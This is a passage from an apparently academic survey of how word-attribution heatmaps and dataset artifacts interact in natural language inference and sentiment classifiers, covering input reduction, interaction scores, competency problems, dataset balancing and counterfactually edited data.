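Balanced labels do not guarantee a neutral reference in a trained network, either. A network that Tongloy and colleagues trained on e-SNLI gave an empty input the label "neutral" with a probability of at least 0.78. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the output for the reference input is near zero, so that the scores describe the text and not the reference. They concede that the reference they chose for text, a row of zeros, is not a valid input to a text network. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives one possible justification for using zeros. If a network adds no constants at any layer, and its other operations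 turn zero into zero, then an input of zeros produces an output of exactly zero for every label. This argument fails for the many networks that do add constants.

A developer can also train the network to treat the reference as uninformative. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) did this with a classifier of molecules. Two thirds of every training batch were copies of an empty molecule, half labelled positive and half negative, and the classifier learned to give it a probability of 0.5. This makes the reference neutral, but if one class were more common than the other, it would probably move the class prior into the word scores instead of revealing it. The network would have to learn that any non-empty input favours the common class, and the scores would spread that tendency over the words.

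*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask token as the reference because masked words appeared constantly in its model's training. It points out that language models that generate text one word at a time have no such token, and that these models never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. With either kind of reference, the scores leave out the model's starting point, which is its output for the reference input. Printing that output next to the scores would at least let readers see it.

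### Removing the words with low scores

A set of highlights also implies that the prediction hardly depends on the other words. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) tested this by removing unimportant words, whereas a deletion test removes important ones. The procedure, called *input reduction*, gives every word a deletion score, using the gradient as an approximation. It deletes the lowest-scoring word, scores the remaining words again, and repeats this as long as the predicted label stays the same. To find very short versions, the search followed up to five alternatives at a time.

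On SNLI they shortened the hypothesis and left the premise whole. The network, a 2017 model called BiMPM, kept its original answer until the hypothesis had an average of 1.50 words left, and in most cases its confidence fell only slightly. In one example the premise is "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". The network correctly predicted contradiction with a probability of 0.977. With the hypothesis reduced to "dancing", it still predicted contradiction, with a probability of 0.706. The premise mentions dancing, so the remaining word does not contradict it.

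Feng and colleagues gave crowd workers reduced versions of examples that the network had classified correctly. The workers' accuracy fell from 76% to 28% on entailments, from 76% to 61% on contradictions, and from 55% to 53% on neutral examples. When they had to choose between a reduced hypothesis and one with the same number of words removed at random, they picked the reduced one 42% to 51% of the time, depending on the label, so the words that were enough for the network looked almost arbitrary to people.

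Feng and colleagues attribute this mainly to overconfidence. Training rewards a network for labeling complete sentences and never teaches it that some inputs support no label. A learned prior could produce the same result, because a network that associates the last remaining word with a label can predict that label without the other words. One of their findings fits this explanation well. When they gave the decomposable attention model 150 reduced SNLI examples, 50 from each class, its predictions matched BiMPM's 81.3% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. Two different networks are more likely to learn the same association from the data than to react to fragments in the same accidental way. Counting how often the surviving words occur with each label in training would help to decide between the explanations.

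Hase and colleagues' objection to deletion applies here as well. A one-word hypothesis is unlike almost anything in SNLI, so the network's answer to it may reveal little about how the network handled the full sentence. Feng and colleagues responded by training the network further, rewarding uncertainty on reduced examples. Accuracy on SNLI stayed at 85.7%, and "dancing" became "two man dancing", which does conflict with a man and a woman. But the average length of the reduced examples rose only to 2.20 words, and people still labeled only 32% of the reduced entailments correctly.

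The reduction also changed the scores of the remaining words. In an example from a question-answering dataset, "advertisement" had the highest deletion score at one step and the lowest at the next, although only the least important word had been removed in between. If the output were a sum of fixed contributions, one for each word, removing a word would not affect the others' scores. Feng and colleagues conclude that a heatmap suggests such a sum to readers even when the network computes something else.

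Feng and colleagues do not always blame the scores, though. In another example, the question was where the Broncos had practised for the Super Bowl, and the text gave a different practice site for the other team. "Broncos" had the lowest score, and deleting it left the network's answer and confidence almost unchanged. They call this a failure of the model, which the low score correctly exposed.

### Highlights from networks with nothing to learn

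The critics' third argument is that a method may favour certain words whatever the network does. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, compared six attribution methods on one network trained on e-SNLI. For integrated gradients and two related methods, punctuation marks made up about a tenth of the tokens that ranked in the top four for each example. The researchers think the methods cause this, because nearly every example is two sentences that each end in a full stop, and a mark that is always there cannot indicate a label.

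That inference is reasonable but could be wrong, because a network can depend on a token that carries no information about the label. Tongloy and colleagues examined cases where a punctuation mark or the marker between the two sentences had the highest score in a network they designed. Deleting that token changed the network's answer in 11 to 18% of these cases. This is far below the 47 to 51% for cases where a word scored highest, but two or three times the rate for a random token.

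A cleaner test requires data in which no word or position is related to the label. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, made three such datasets. Every text had 20 tokens in random order and a random label. In one dataset the tokens were "table", "the" and full stops, in another they were full stops and commas, and in the third they were different punctuation marks that each occurred once. On each dataset, the researchers trained ten copies of BERT and ten of ModernBERT, a more recent design, each with a different random seed. As expected, the networks did no better than chance on new texts. The researchers then applied six attribution methods and recorded which token each method scored highest in each test text.

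With nothing to find, the top token should be equally likely to be in any position, and no kind of token should be favoured. Kamp and colleagues measured departures from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. They used it in three ways:

- *Bias-cons* compares the ten copies of a network with one another. A low value means that the same preference appears in every copy.
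- *Bias-agg* combines the ten copies and compares the result with an even spread.
- *Bias-attr* compares one method's choices with those of the other methods on the same kind of network.

The table gives Bias-agg, averaged over the six methods.

| Tokens in the texts | BERT, position | ModernBERT, position | BERT, kind of token | ModernBERT, kind of token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
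| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Overall, ModernBERT's highlights depended less on position than BERT's and more on the kind of token. Bias-cons had the same pattern, averaging 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT on position, and 0.19 and 0.23 on the kind of token. Random noise could not account for these patterns, according to a statistical test. The plain gradient had the strongest position bias in most of the comparisons, reaching 0.66 for ModernBERT on full stops and commas, where integrated gradients had 0.16. On position, the method with the highest Bias-attr also had the highest Bias-agg in all six combinations of network and dataset, so a method that disagrees with the others is somewhat suspect.

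The deletion test has two versions, *comprehensiveness* (which removes the highlighted tokens) and *sufficiency* (which keeps only those tokens), and neither detected any of this. Kamp and colleagues measured both as the drop in the probability of the correct label on the dataset of different punctuation marks. On that dataset, the plain gradient's choice of token in ModernBERT was 0.56 away from an even spread, the largest such bias in the study. Its sufficiency and comprehensiveness were both zero, and those of the other methods were between −0.07 and 0.01. Zero is normally a good result for sufficiency and a bad one for comprehensiveness, but here both were near zero because the network's output barely changed whichever tokens were removed.

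The experiment shows that orderly highlights can come from a network that has learned nothing useful about the task. It is less clear that the methods cause the pattern. Some token always ranks first, even if all the scores are tiny, and a network may really respond slightly more to its first token because of how it was built or pretrained. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that Bias-agg combines the influence of the network and the method. Differences between methods on the same network cannot come from the network alone, but the methods measure different things, so their results may differ even when they are accurate.

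The bias may also matter less when the text contains a real signal. Kamp and colleagues trained the same networks to recognise texts about causes and effects, and the networks achieved an F1 score above 0.98. Each text had three sentences, which the researchers presented in all six orders so that each sentence appeared equally often in each position. The highlights moved with the sentences fairly well. For texts that described causes, ModernBERT's position bias ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with a version of SHAP. These numbers are not strictly comparable with the others, because three positions leave less room for bias than twenty.

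### Scores for pairs of words

The critics' usual remedy is to score interactions. For two words $i$ and $j$, with the rest of the text held fixed, the simplest interaction score is

$$f(ij) - f(i) - f(j) + f(\text{none}),$$

where $f(ij)$ is the output with both words present, $f(i)$ and $f(j)$ are the outputs with only one of them, and $f(\text{none})$ is the output with neither. If each word adds a fixed amount whether or not the other is there, the four terms cancel to zero. In the jogging example, the classifier with the pair prior gets $0.697 + 2.193 + 2.193 - 2.193 = 2.890$, and the one with two word priors gets 0. The interaction score thus separates two classifiers that have identical word scores.

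However, the result depends on the scale. With probabilities instead of log odds, the classifier with two word priors gets $0.67 - 0.32 - 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.13$. This apparent interaction arises only because the conversion from log odds to probabilities is nonlinear.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extend integrated gradients to pairs. A word's integrated-gradients score is itself a function of the input, so they apply the method a second time, to that score, and find how much word $j$ contributes to the score of word $i$. The result, which they call *Integrated Hessians*, is

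$$\Gamma_{ij} = d_i\,d_j \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 st\,H_{ij}(x' + st\,d)\,ds\,dt ,$$

where $d = x - x'$ is the difference between the input and the reference input, and $H_{ij}$ is the output's second derivative, which measures how fast the slope for $i$ changes as $j$ changes.

The $\Gamma_{ij}$, including a term for each word by itself, sum to the difference between the output and the reference output. Janizek and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a network that has two on-off inputs and gives a high output when exactly one of them is on. Integrated gradients gives the same scores when both are on as when both are off, although two effects cancelled in the first case and nothing happened in the second. Integrated Hessians shows the cancellation as a negative interaction. The invented table of "red" and "blue" has this structure, because contradiction is likely when exactly one of the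 two colour words is "blue".

Their examples from film reviews suggest that interactions can sometimes show whether a model is processing a phrase as a whole or just its individual words. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, correctly classified "this movie was not bad" as positive, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler network classified the sentence as negative, mostly because of negative interactions such as the one between "movie" and "bad". In "painfully funny", "painfully" had a negative effect by itself but interacted positively with "funny".

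In the jogging example, with the sliding switches used above, Integrated Hessians assigns only half of the pair's 2.890 to the pair. It gives 0.7225 to "sleeping" with "running", 0.7225 to "running" with "sleeping", and 0.7225 to each word by itself, even though neither word has a separate effect.

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, propose a principle that rules this out. If the output is a sum of terms that involve separate groups of words, each group's score should equal its own term. Their method, *Archipelago*, satisfies the principle under certain assumptions by placing a group $I$ alone in an otherwise empty input,

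$$\phi(I) = f(\text{only } I) - f(\text{none}),$$

where "none" now means that the whole text is missing. The pair in the jogging example gets $2.197 - (-0.693) = 2.890$.

Tsang and colleagues also argue that the four-term formula is good for detecting interactions but misleading as a measure of contribution. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower a review's score by 2 when alone, but by only 3 together, because the second word adds less. The formula gives $-3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 1$, a positive number for two negative words. Archipelago gives −3. Janizek and colleagues found the same effect in DistilBERT and regard it as informative, because it shows that each additional negative adjective matters less. The formula measures interaction, while Archipelago measures the pair's total effect, which can be large without any interaction. The classifier with two word priors would also get 2.890 for its pair.

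For this reason, Archipelago first uses the four-term formula to find which words interact. An SNLI premise and hypothesis of average length have 22 tokens between them, which makes 231 pairs, or 112 counting only pairs that span the two sentences. Testing that many pairs is practical for one example. But when two interacting pairs share a word, Archipelago merges them into one group. In a classifier that processed the jogging premise correctly, "sleeping" would interact with "was" and "now" as well as with "running". All four words would then share one group and one score, so the reader could no longer see the pair separately from the evidence against it.

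### Methods for two sentences

Scoring all pairs is slow for longer texts, so many interaction methods consider only neighbouring words and miss the comparisons between sentences that NLI requires. *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2021) looks for groups of related words instead. In its example, a network correctly finds a contradiction between a sentence about an electric guitar and one about a banjo. The four words with the highest individual scores are "man", "banjo", "guitar" and "a", but "man" and "a" seem irrelevant.

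Their method gives every word a probability of belonging to each of several groups and gives every group a probability of being the important one. It repeatedly picks a group, hides all the other words, and adjusts the probabilities so that the network's original label survives. A word's final score is

$$\theta_i = \sum_{g} \phi_i(g)\,\psi(g),$$

where $\phi_i(g)$ is the probability that word $i$ belongs to group $g$ and $\psi(g)$ is the importance of the group. In the example, "electric", "guitar" and "banjo" come out on top. With a small number of groups, the cost grows in proportion to the number of words instead of its square.

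Chen and colleagues add a term to the procedure that spreads each sentence's words evenly over the groups, so every group contains words from both sentences. If the network relied only on "sleeping" in the hypothesis, the method would still tend to group it with a premise word. A group that spans both sentences is therefore not evidence that the network compared them. The final output is also one score per word, so anyone who sees only the scores still faces the original difficulty.

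In *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) had three annotators work on each of 7,071 examples, 3,865 from SNLI and the rest from a fact-checking dataset. The annotators linked phrases in one text to phrases in the other and marked each link as a synonym, an antonym or a more general term. For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", they would mark "two women" and "two men" as antonyms, and likewise "are running" and "are walking". The researchers then removed the linked phrases from the input of six trained language models, or kept only those phrases, and compared the effect with that of doing the same to random phrases and to links with one end replaced at random. They conclude that the models rely on the same interactions as people do, especially where the annotators agreed.

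This is better evidence than agreement between highlighted words, because replacing one end of a link tests whether both phrases matter. It still cannot show whether the model used the full sentences or a learned prior for the word pair. "Running" and "walking" are opposed for a human reader and probably also occur together in many contradictions, so the link would be important either way. The annotators also knew the correct label and could mark antonyms only in contradictions. They would have linked "sleeping" to "running" for the plain premise but not for the jogging premise, where the correct label is entailment. A model's link between those words would therefore match the human links in the first case and conflict with them in the second, only because the annotators knew the label.

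### What an interaction score leaves open

Interaction scores answer the complaint that word scores cannot represent pairs, but they don't show where a pair's influence comes from. Janizek and colleagues acknowledge that if a network has learned a misleading association, its interaction scores will reflect it. The scores describe causes of the model's output, which need not be causes of anything in the world. In the invented example, the interaction between "sleeping" and "running" is 2.890 with both the jogging premise, where the classifier is wrong, and the plain premise, where it is right.

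A defender of interaction scores could reply that this constancy is a clue. If the classifier had used "was" and "now" to infer that the man is no longer asleep, the interaction between "sleeping" and "running" should have shrunk when those words were present. Comparing the same pair's interaction in different sentences could therefore show whether the classifier takes context into account. Tsang and colleagues already compute this interaction twice, once with the rest of the text present and once with it absent, but they average the squares of the two results, which discards the difference.

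Even if the interaction between the two words is 2.890 in every sentence, it has two possible explanations. The classifier may have counted 180 contradictions among 200 examples with these words. Or it may have learned, correctly, that nobody sleeps and runs at the same time, and missed only how "was" changes the meaning of "sleeping".

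## The view that a learned association is often proper evidence

A classifier can learn what "sleeping" and "running" mean only from data, and it can learn that they exclude each other from many examples labeled as contradictions that contain both words. On this view, the pair's contribution in the jogging example is legitimate evidence, and the classifier erred by giving "now jogging" too little weight against it. When the premise is "A man is sleeping", highlights on "sleeping" and "running" show the right reason for the right label. They mislead only readers who assume that the classifier would also have responded to a "was" or a "now".

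Poliak and colleagues allow for this view. Their hypothesis-only model got some answers right by using general knowledge, such as that people are sentient and campaigns are not. They call a model that exploits regularities of the real world "not strictly wrong", but they want researchers to know which examples it can solve this way, since only the others test whether it uses the premise. They are more worried about statistical irregularities in the data, such as the workers' habit of contradicting a caption by writing that the people in it are sleeping. But "sleeping" is an example of both. Workers overused it because it was an easy way to contradict a caption, since sleeping rules out most of what people do in photographs.

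### Why no single word should predict the label

Gardner and colleagues set a much stricter standard. Their argument starts from the fact that context can change what any word contributes to a text. "Amazing" usually expresses praise, but not after a negation or in a sarcastic review. A competent speaker knows this and would not judge a review by that word alone. Understanding language therefore consists in combining words, and a task that tests understanding should put all the information about the label into the combinations. They call a task a *competency problem* if each word, taken alone, leaves every label equally likely:

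$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{|Y|} ,$$

where $x_i$ is the presence of a word, $y$ is a label and $|Y|$ is the number of labels. In SNLI, only a third of the examples with "sleeping" could then be contradictions. Any departure from this is spurious by their definition, whatever its cause.

Annotators' writing habits cause such departures. Instructions and common word usage push all annotators in the same direction, so employing more of them would not average these habits out. A classifier trained on their examples learns how people tend to write when they have a certain label in mind, which Gardner and colleagues call "extra-linguistic".

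Gardner and colleagues also tested whether classifiers learn these associations. For each label, they took the 50 words most strongly associated with it, by the $z$-statistic, and the 50 least. They gave each word by itself to ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, after training it on SNLI. Relative to the least associated words, the most associated words raised the probability of their label by an average of 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. Gardner and colleagues caution that a network may treat a lone word differently from the same word in a sentence. The test also gives the network no other evidence. If all one knows about an SNLI example is that it contains "sleeping", contradiction is the best guess. The experiment is good evidence that the network has learned word priors, but it does not show whether those priors override other evidence.

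Gardner and colleagues concede that "amazing" is useful for sorting real film reviews, and object to it only in a test of whether a machine understands language. They also exempt some strong associations from being artifacts. In "They have a photo of Paris", the phrase "of Paris" belongs to "photo" and not to "have", and this is true of nearly every sentence with "have" and "of", because the grammar almost determines it. The same reasoning seems to exempt "sunset" and "sunrise". Their condition applies only to single words, so the invented table of "red" and "blue" meets it exactly even though its word pairs predict the label.

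### Words that predict the label and words that change it

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the competency condition treats very different associations alike. If reviewers like pizza, then both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive review. Reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but they would hardly use "amazing" as an insult. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" does not. A word is *informative* if the label's probability depends on whether the word is present. The label is *invariant* to a word if replacing the word never changes the label. "Pizza" is informative here, but the label is invariant to it.

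Eisenstein constructs a small artificial language to find out when a word is uninformative. Every review in it has a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. Suppose half the reviews are positive, and reviewers state their opinion directly ("was amazing") nine times out of ten and negate the opposite ("wasn't terrible") the tenth time. Then 90% of the reviews with a positive adjective are positive, even though the reviewers are neither careless nor biased. The verb and the adjective would both be uninformative only if half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones used negation, making "wasn't terrible" as common as "was amazing". A larger grammar would require more such coincidences, and Eisenstein concludes that the competency condition will almost never hold.

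Even in that perfectly balanced language, replacing "amazing" with "terrible" reverses every review, so the label can depend on a word that is uninformative on its own. A word like "pizza" can be informative even though changing it would leave the label the same, and Eisenstein would remove only associations of this kind. Identifying them takes knowledge of the task, because word counts can't show whether changing a word would change the label.

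Eisenstein admits that this criterion does not single out negation. Intuitively, "amazing" expresses the sentiment and "wasn't" only reverses it, but changing either word changes the label. Changing "not" also changes the label in NLI, where the word's association with a label was one of those that first made researchers suspicious of the datasets.

### What balancing the data would remove

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that context can change a word's effect and point out that it can also change a phrase's effect. In their example training set, "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets the competency condition. A model can still memorise the phrases and then call "not very good" positive because it contains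 "very good". Balancing pairs of words would leave the same problem with longer phrases, and balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn.

They leave open whether there is a useful amount of balancing between these extremes, and there may be more room for one than they suggest. In their second example, the label depends on whether two digits differ. They balance the pairs by adding copies marked with an asterisk and giving those copies the opposite labels, and they hold that no model could then learn the rule. But a model that uses the asterisk along with both digits can still get every label right.

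Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that balancing is undesirable even where it is possible. Texts leave most things unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with what the two call *fallback meanings*, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. A model trained on data without these regularities would not know them. The two do not, however, want models to fall back on social stereotypes, such as the association of professions with a gender.

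They would often prefer a model to abstain or ask when the text does not make the answer clear. They gave a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or complaint. The model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence. Three attribution methods, including integrated gradients, each placed "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. It is only one sentence, as they say, but it shows how a model can make an unjustified prediction from a sound association. "Great" usually expresses praise, which could justify a tentative guess but not near-certainty.

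Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested the effect of erasing an association from a network itself. They compared two features of MultiNLI examples. One was "!!", which they added to a quarter of the examples and which went with the neutral label 90% of the time. The other was word overlap between premise and hypothesis. They balanced the labels for each feature, trained RoBERTa, and then gradually erased the feature from its internal representation of the text. Erasing "!!" had little effect on accuracy. Erasing word overlap sharply lowered accuracy on non-entailments with high overlap, the examples on which a bias towards entailment does the most harm. Joshi and colleagues explain that the network needs to register the shared words to work out what their arrangement implies. If so, deleting an association of this kind is a poor repair,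 because it also removes the network's ability to recognise exceptions to the association.

### Three word pairs compared

Joshi and colleagues distinguish such features by two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that an example's label would change if another suitable word replaced the feature. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. "Not" has high necessity for contradiction, since without it the contradiction often disappears, but low sufficiency, since many sentences with "not" contradict nothing. The name of a film's director has low necessity and low sufficiency for the sentiment of a review.

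Suppose a premise describes a man doing tricks on a bike, and the hypothesis says he is practising for a competition. Workers often invented purposes in SNLI, so the pair ("bike", "competition") may well be associated with the neutral label there. The label would still be neutral if "competition" were replaced with "film" or "bet", because the premise mentions no purpose. The word "competition" itself has little to do with the label. In a collection of sports reports, the same pair could easily be associated with entailment.

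"Sunset" and "sunrise" are different, because replacing one often removes the contradiction. The pair is also nearly sufficient for a contradiction, at least in SNLI, where both sentences describe the same scene. But it has exceptions too. "The fishermen who left at sunset are returning at sunrise" entails "The fishermen are returning at sunrise".

"Sleeping" and "running" are therefore the same kind of pair as "sunset" and "sunrise". In both pairs, the words matter to the label, but something else in the text can cancel their effect. The pairs differ only in how often that happens, which depends on the texts collected. Replacing words separates the "competition" pair from these two fairly well, but there is no sharp line between antonyms and pairs whose effect a modifier can cancel. A classifier should learn both associations, and it makes mistakes when it has not learned what cancels them.

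This changes how one might read the results on HANS, where networks predicted entailment from shared words. Joshi and colleagues found that RoBERTa was right on 56.2% of the HANS non-entailments but 93.6% of the MultiNLI non-entailments with many shared words. For BERT, the figures were 12.9% and 82.5%. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than from relying too much on shared words. However, the MultiNLI figures could overstate the models' ability, because a negation in the premise makes many of those non-entailments easy to identify.

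### Whether the association survives a change of data

One way to separate knowledge from habit is to ask whether an association would still hold in another context or dataset. Eisenstein suggests this should work because how often people say something varies from one kind of text to another, while basic facts about what words mean are stable. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) applies the idea by comparing how important each word is to models trained on different datasets. It assumes that "good" and "terrible" will matter in all of them, whereas a word like "bread" that matters in only one is probably a shortcut.

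In NLI, the results depend heavily on the choice of the second dataset. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) trained hypothesis-only models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on other datasets. They measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a label a higher probability for an example with that label than for one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

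| Trained on | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | SICK | JOCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.850 | 0.631 | 0.625 | 0.508 |
| MultiNLI | 0.648 | 0.725 | 0.608 | 0.459 |

SNLI and MultiNLI used the same writing task, so unsurprisingly some habits carry over between them. The carry-over to SICK is more surprising, because rules produced its sentence pairs before people labelled them. *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) notes that SICK resembles SNLI in subject matter, which may be part of the reason. In JOCI, a program generated the hypotheses. What the model had learned from SNLI was useless there, even though the JOCI premises in this test came from SNLI. What it had learned from MultiNLI was slightly misleading.

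Testing whether an association survives a change of author is no more reliable. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, report that "sleeping" goes with the contradiction label 84% of the time in SNLI and 91% of the time in data written by GPT-4. But GPT-4 had received the same instructions as the SNLI workers, so the association survived a change of author without a change in the writing task that encouraged people to use "sleeping" in contradictions.

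The transfer criterion can also wrongly reject proper evidence. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words are associated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text that people write under more natural conditions. "Not" therefore counts as a dataset habit under this criterion, even though no one could do the task while ignoring it.

Training a classifier to rely less on these associations can raise its accuracy on some datasets and lower it on others. Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary NLI network on MultiNLI, giving less weight to examples whose label could be predicted from the hypothesis alone. Its accuracy rose from 41.2% to 48.6% on JOCI and fell from 68.5% to 61.4% on SNLI. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* reports that similar training helped on 9 of 12 other datasets. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the patterns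 are a defect of the data or partly natural.

In product reviews, a word can predict sentiment for reasons other than its meaning or an annotator's habit. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained simple classifiers on Amazon reviews, 200,000 for each of five product categories. In reviews of car products, "fit" predicts a negative review. Buyers expect a part to fit, so they mention fit mainly when it doesn't. The classifiers did well on new reviews (F1 of at least 0.90), and Qu and colleagues looked for words whose associations generalise, so the association is not an accident of the sample. But it might well reverse in reviews of clothes, where buyers praise a good fit.

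A reader who sees "fit" highlighted as evidence of a complaint may suspect a fault in the classifier, although the association is sound for car parts. The same reader may too readily accept "sleeping" and "running" as evidence of a contradiction, because the reason for that association is obvious. Either association can be wrong for a particular text. "These mats fit perfectly" is praise, and a man who was sleeping earlier can be jogging now without contradiction.

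## How to test whether a highlighted word reflects the sentence or the training data

A classifier can highlight "sleeping" and "running" because it detects a conflict between the two sentences, or because those words usually came with the contradiction label in training. Researchers can distinguish these cases by changing the premise to put the sleeping in the past, which removes the conflict. The pair should keep its full influence only if the classifier relies on the training association. Each available test leaves some other explanation open, so researchers need several to reach a conclusion.

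### Estimating the prior

The first step is to find out which label the words alone predict. Counts can show this for common word pairs. In the invented data, 180 of the 200 examples with "sleeping" and "running" were contradictions. Most pairs are too rare for a reliable count, so for those a researcher can train a simple linear classifier on the same data and read its weights.

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, used linear classifiers in this way to examine the explanations that DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, wrote for its own answers. DeepSeek-R1 sorted film reviews (IMDB), news items (AG News) and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies (WikiOntology). A linear classifier gives each word or two-word phrase a weight for each label. Patil multiplied this weight by a measure of the word's prominence in the text. The result is positive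 for a word that supports the label and negative for one that contradicts it. The table shows the share of the five strongest supporting words and the five strongest contradicting words that DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned, with logistic regression as the linear classifier.

| Texts | Supporting, model right | Supporting, model wrong | Contradicting, model right | Contradicting, model wrong |
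|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | 0.515 | 0.302 | 0.120 | 0.211 |
| AG News | 0.534 | 0.472 | 0.154 | 0.247 |
| IMDB | 0.277 | 0.212 | 0.130 | 0.198 |

Explanations of wrong answers mention fewer supporting words and more contradicting ones, a pattern Patil calls *support-contra asymmetry*. Its meaning depends on whose label the words support or contradict. Patil describes calculating this from the linear classifier's own prediction. In that case, when the language model is wrong and the linear classifier is right, the "contradicting" words favour some wrong label, possibly the one the language model chose. Any justification of that label would tend to mention them, whether or not they had influenced the language model.

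A further experiment on AG News gives more direct evidence of influence. After Patil removed random words, the model classified 85.4% of the news items correctly. Removing contradicting words instead raised this to 87.7%. It corrected 270 answers and made 98 correct ones wrong, so some of these words had probably misled the model. Removing supporting words gave an accuracy of 84.8%, only slightly lower than with random removal and about the same as for the unaltered texts.

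Patil cautions that such a comparison measures agreement with an outside standard, not with the language model's own reasoning. A count table has the same limit, since it describes only what a network could have learned. A linear classifier that uses single words and neighbouring words as features also misses any association between a premise word and a hypothesis word, unless the researcher adds features for such pairs, as Bowman and colleagues did.

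A hypothesis-only model misses patterns that pair a word in the premise with a word in the hypothesis, so its failure to predict the labels does not prove that a dataset is free of such patterns. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber demonstrate this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) with a dataset they built. Each premise contains one code word and each hypothesis contains another, and the two together determine the label.

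| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

A model can't predict the label from one code word alone, just as it can't from "red" or "blue" alone in the invented table of colour words. But a model that sees both code words can get every label right without understanding any language.

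Feng and colleagues then looked for such patterns in SNLI itself. A BERT classifier was right on 70.1% of examples when given only the hypothesis. When also given the last noun of the premise, it was right on 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only version got wrong. For example, the classifier correctly predicted a contradiction from the noun "camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying". The most similar training examples had children smiling at a camera in the premise and crying in the hypothesis. A hypothesis-only test could not have found this word-pair prior. The researchers count the gain as an artifact because they regard the extra noun as useless to a person. That seems too strict, since people tend to smile at cameras, and a person guessing from that one word might well give the same answer.

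### Collecting conflict cases

Once the favoured label is known, a researcher can compare the classifier's accuracy on the conflict cases with its accuracy on the rest. A large gap suggests reliance on the prior, but conflict cases may simply be harder. If difficulty were the only cause, the errors would probably be spread over both wrong labels, whereas a classifier relying on the prior would mostly choose the label the prior favours. A classifier that tends to predict contradiction in general could produce the same result, so the conflict cases should include pairs whose priors favour other labels.

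Natural conflict cases are scarce, as the small groups in the word-swap experiments showed, but people can write more. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to edit SNLI premises to make each of the other two labels correct, without changing the hypothesis or making unnecessary edits. Other workers checked the new labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. In a separate task, workers also edited hypotheses.

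A hypothesis-only model doesn't see the premise, so its prediction stays the same when the premise is edited. If it predicts the original label, it is wrong on both edited versions. If it predicts another label, it is right on one of the two. A model that is right on 69% of the originals should therefore be right on 15.5% of the edited examples, which is half of the remaining 31%. The measured accuracy was 15.4%.

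| Model | Training examples | Original test examples | Edited premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | 500,000 from SNLI | 69.0% | 15.4% |
| BERT, both sentences | 500,000 from SNLI | 90.4% | 54.3% |
| BERT, both sentences | 8,300 from SNLI | 77.8% | 44.6% |
| BERT, both sentences | 8,300, mostly edited | 73.5% | 64.6% |

BERT did far better on the edited premises than a model that ignored them could have, so it used the premise. But its accuracy fell by 36 points. Part of this fall may be unrelated to priors, because the edited examples seem to be harder. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on 3,300 examples with edited premises, it got only 66.3% of similar test examples right. When they trained it on half as many original examples, it got 72.2% of the original test examples right. The last two rows of the table give a fairer comparison because the amount of training data is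 the same. Replacing most of the original examples with edited ones raised accuracy on edited premises by 20 points and lowered it on the originals by about 4. BERT could evidently make better use of the premise than the ordinary data had taught it to.

The same division into two groups works for highlights. If a method highlights "sleeping" and "running" as strongly in conflict cases as elsewhere, and scores "was" and "now" near zero, that is what one would expect from a prior. However, the two groups contain different sentences, and other differences between them could affect the scores.

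### Editing the sentence around a pair

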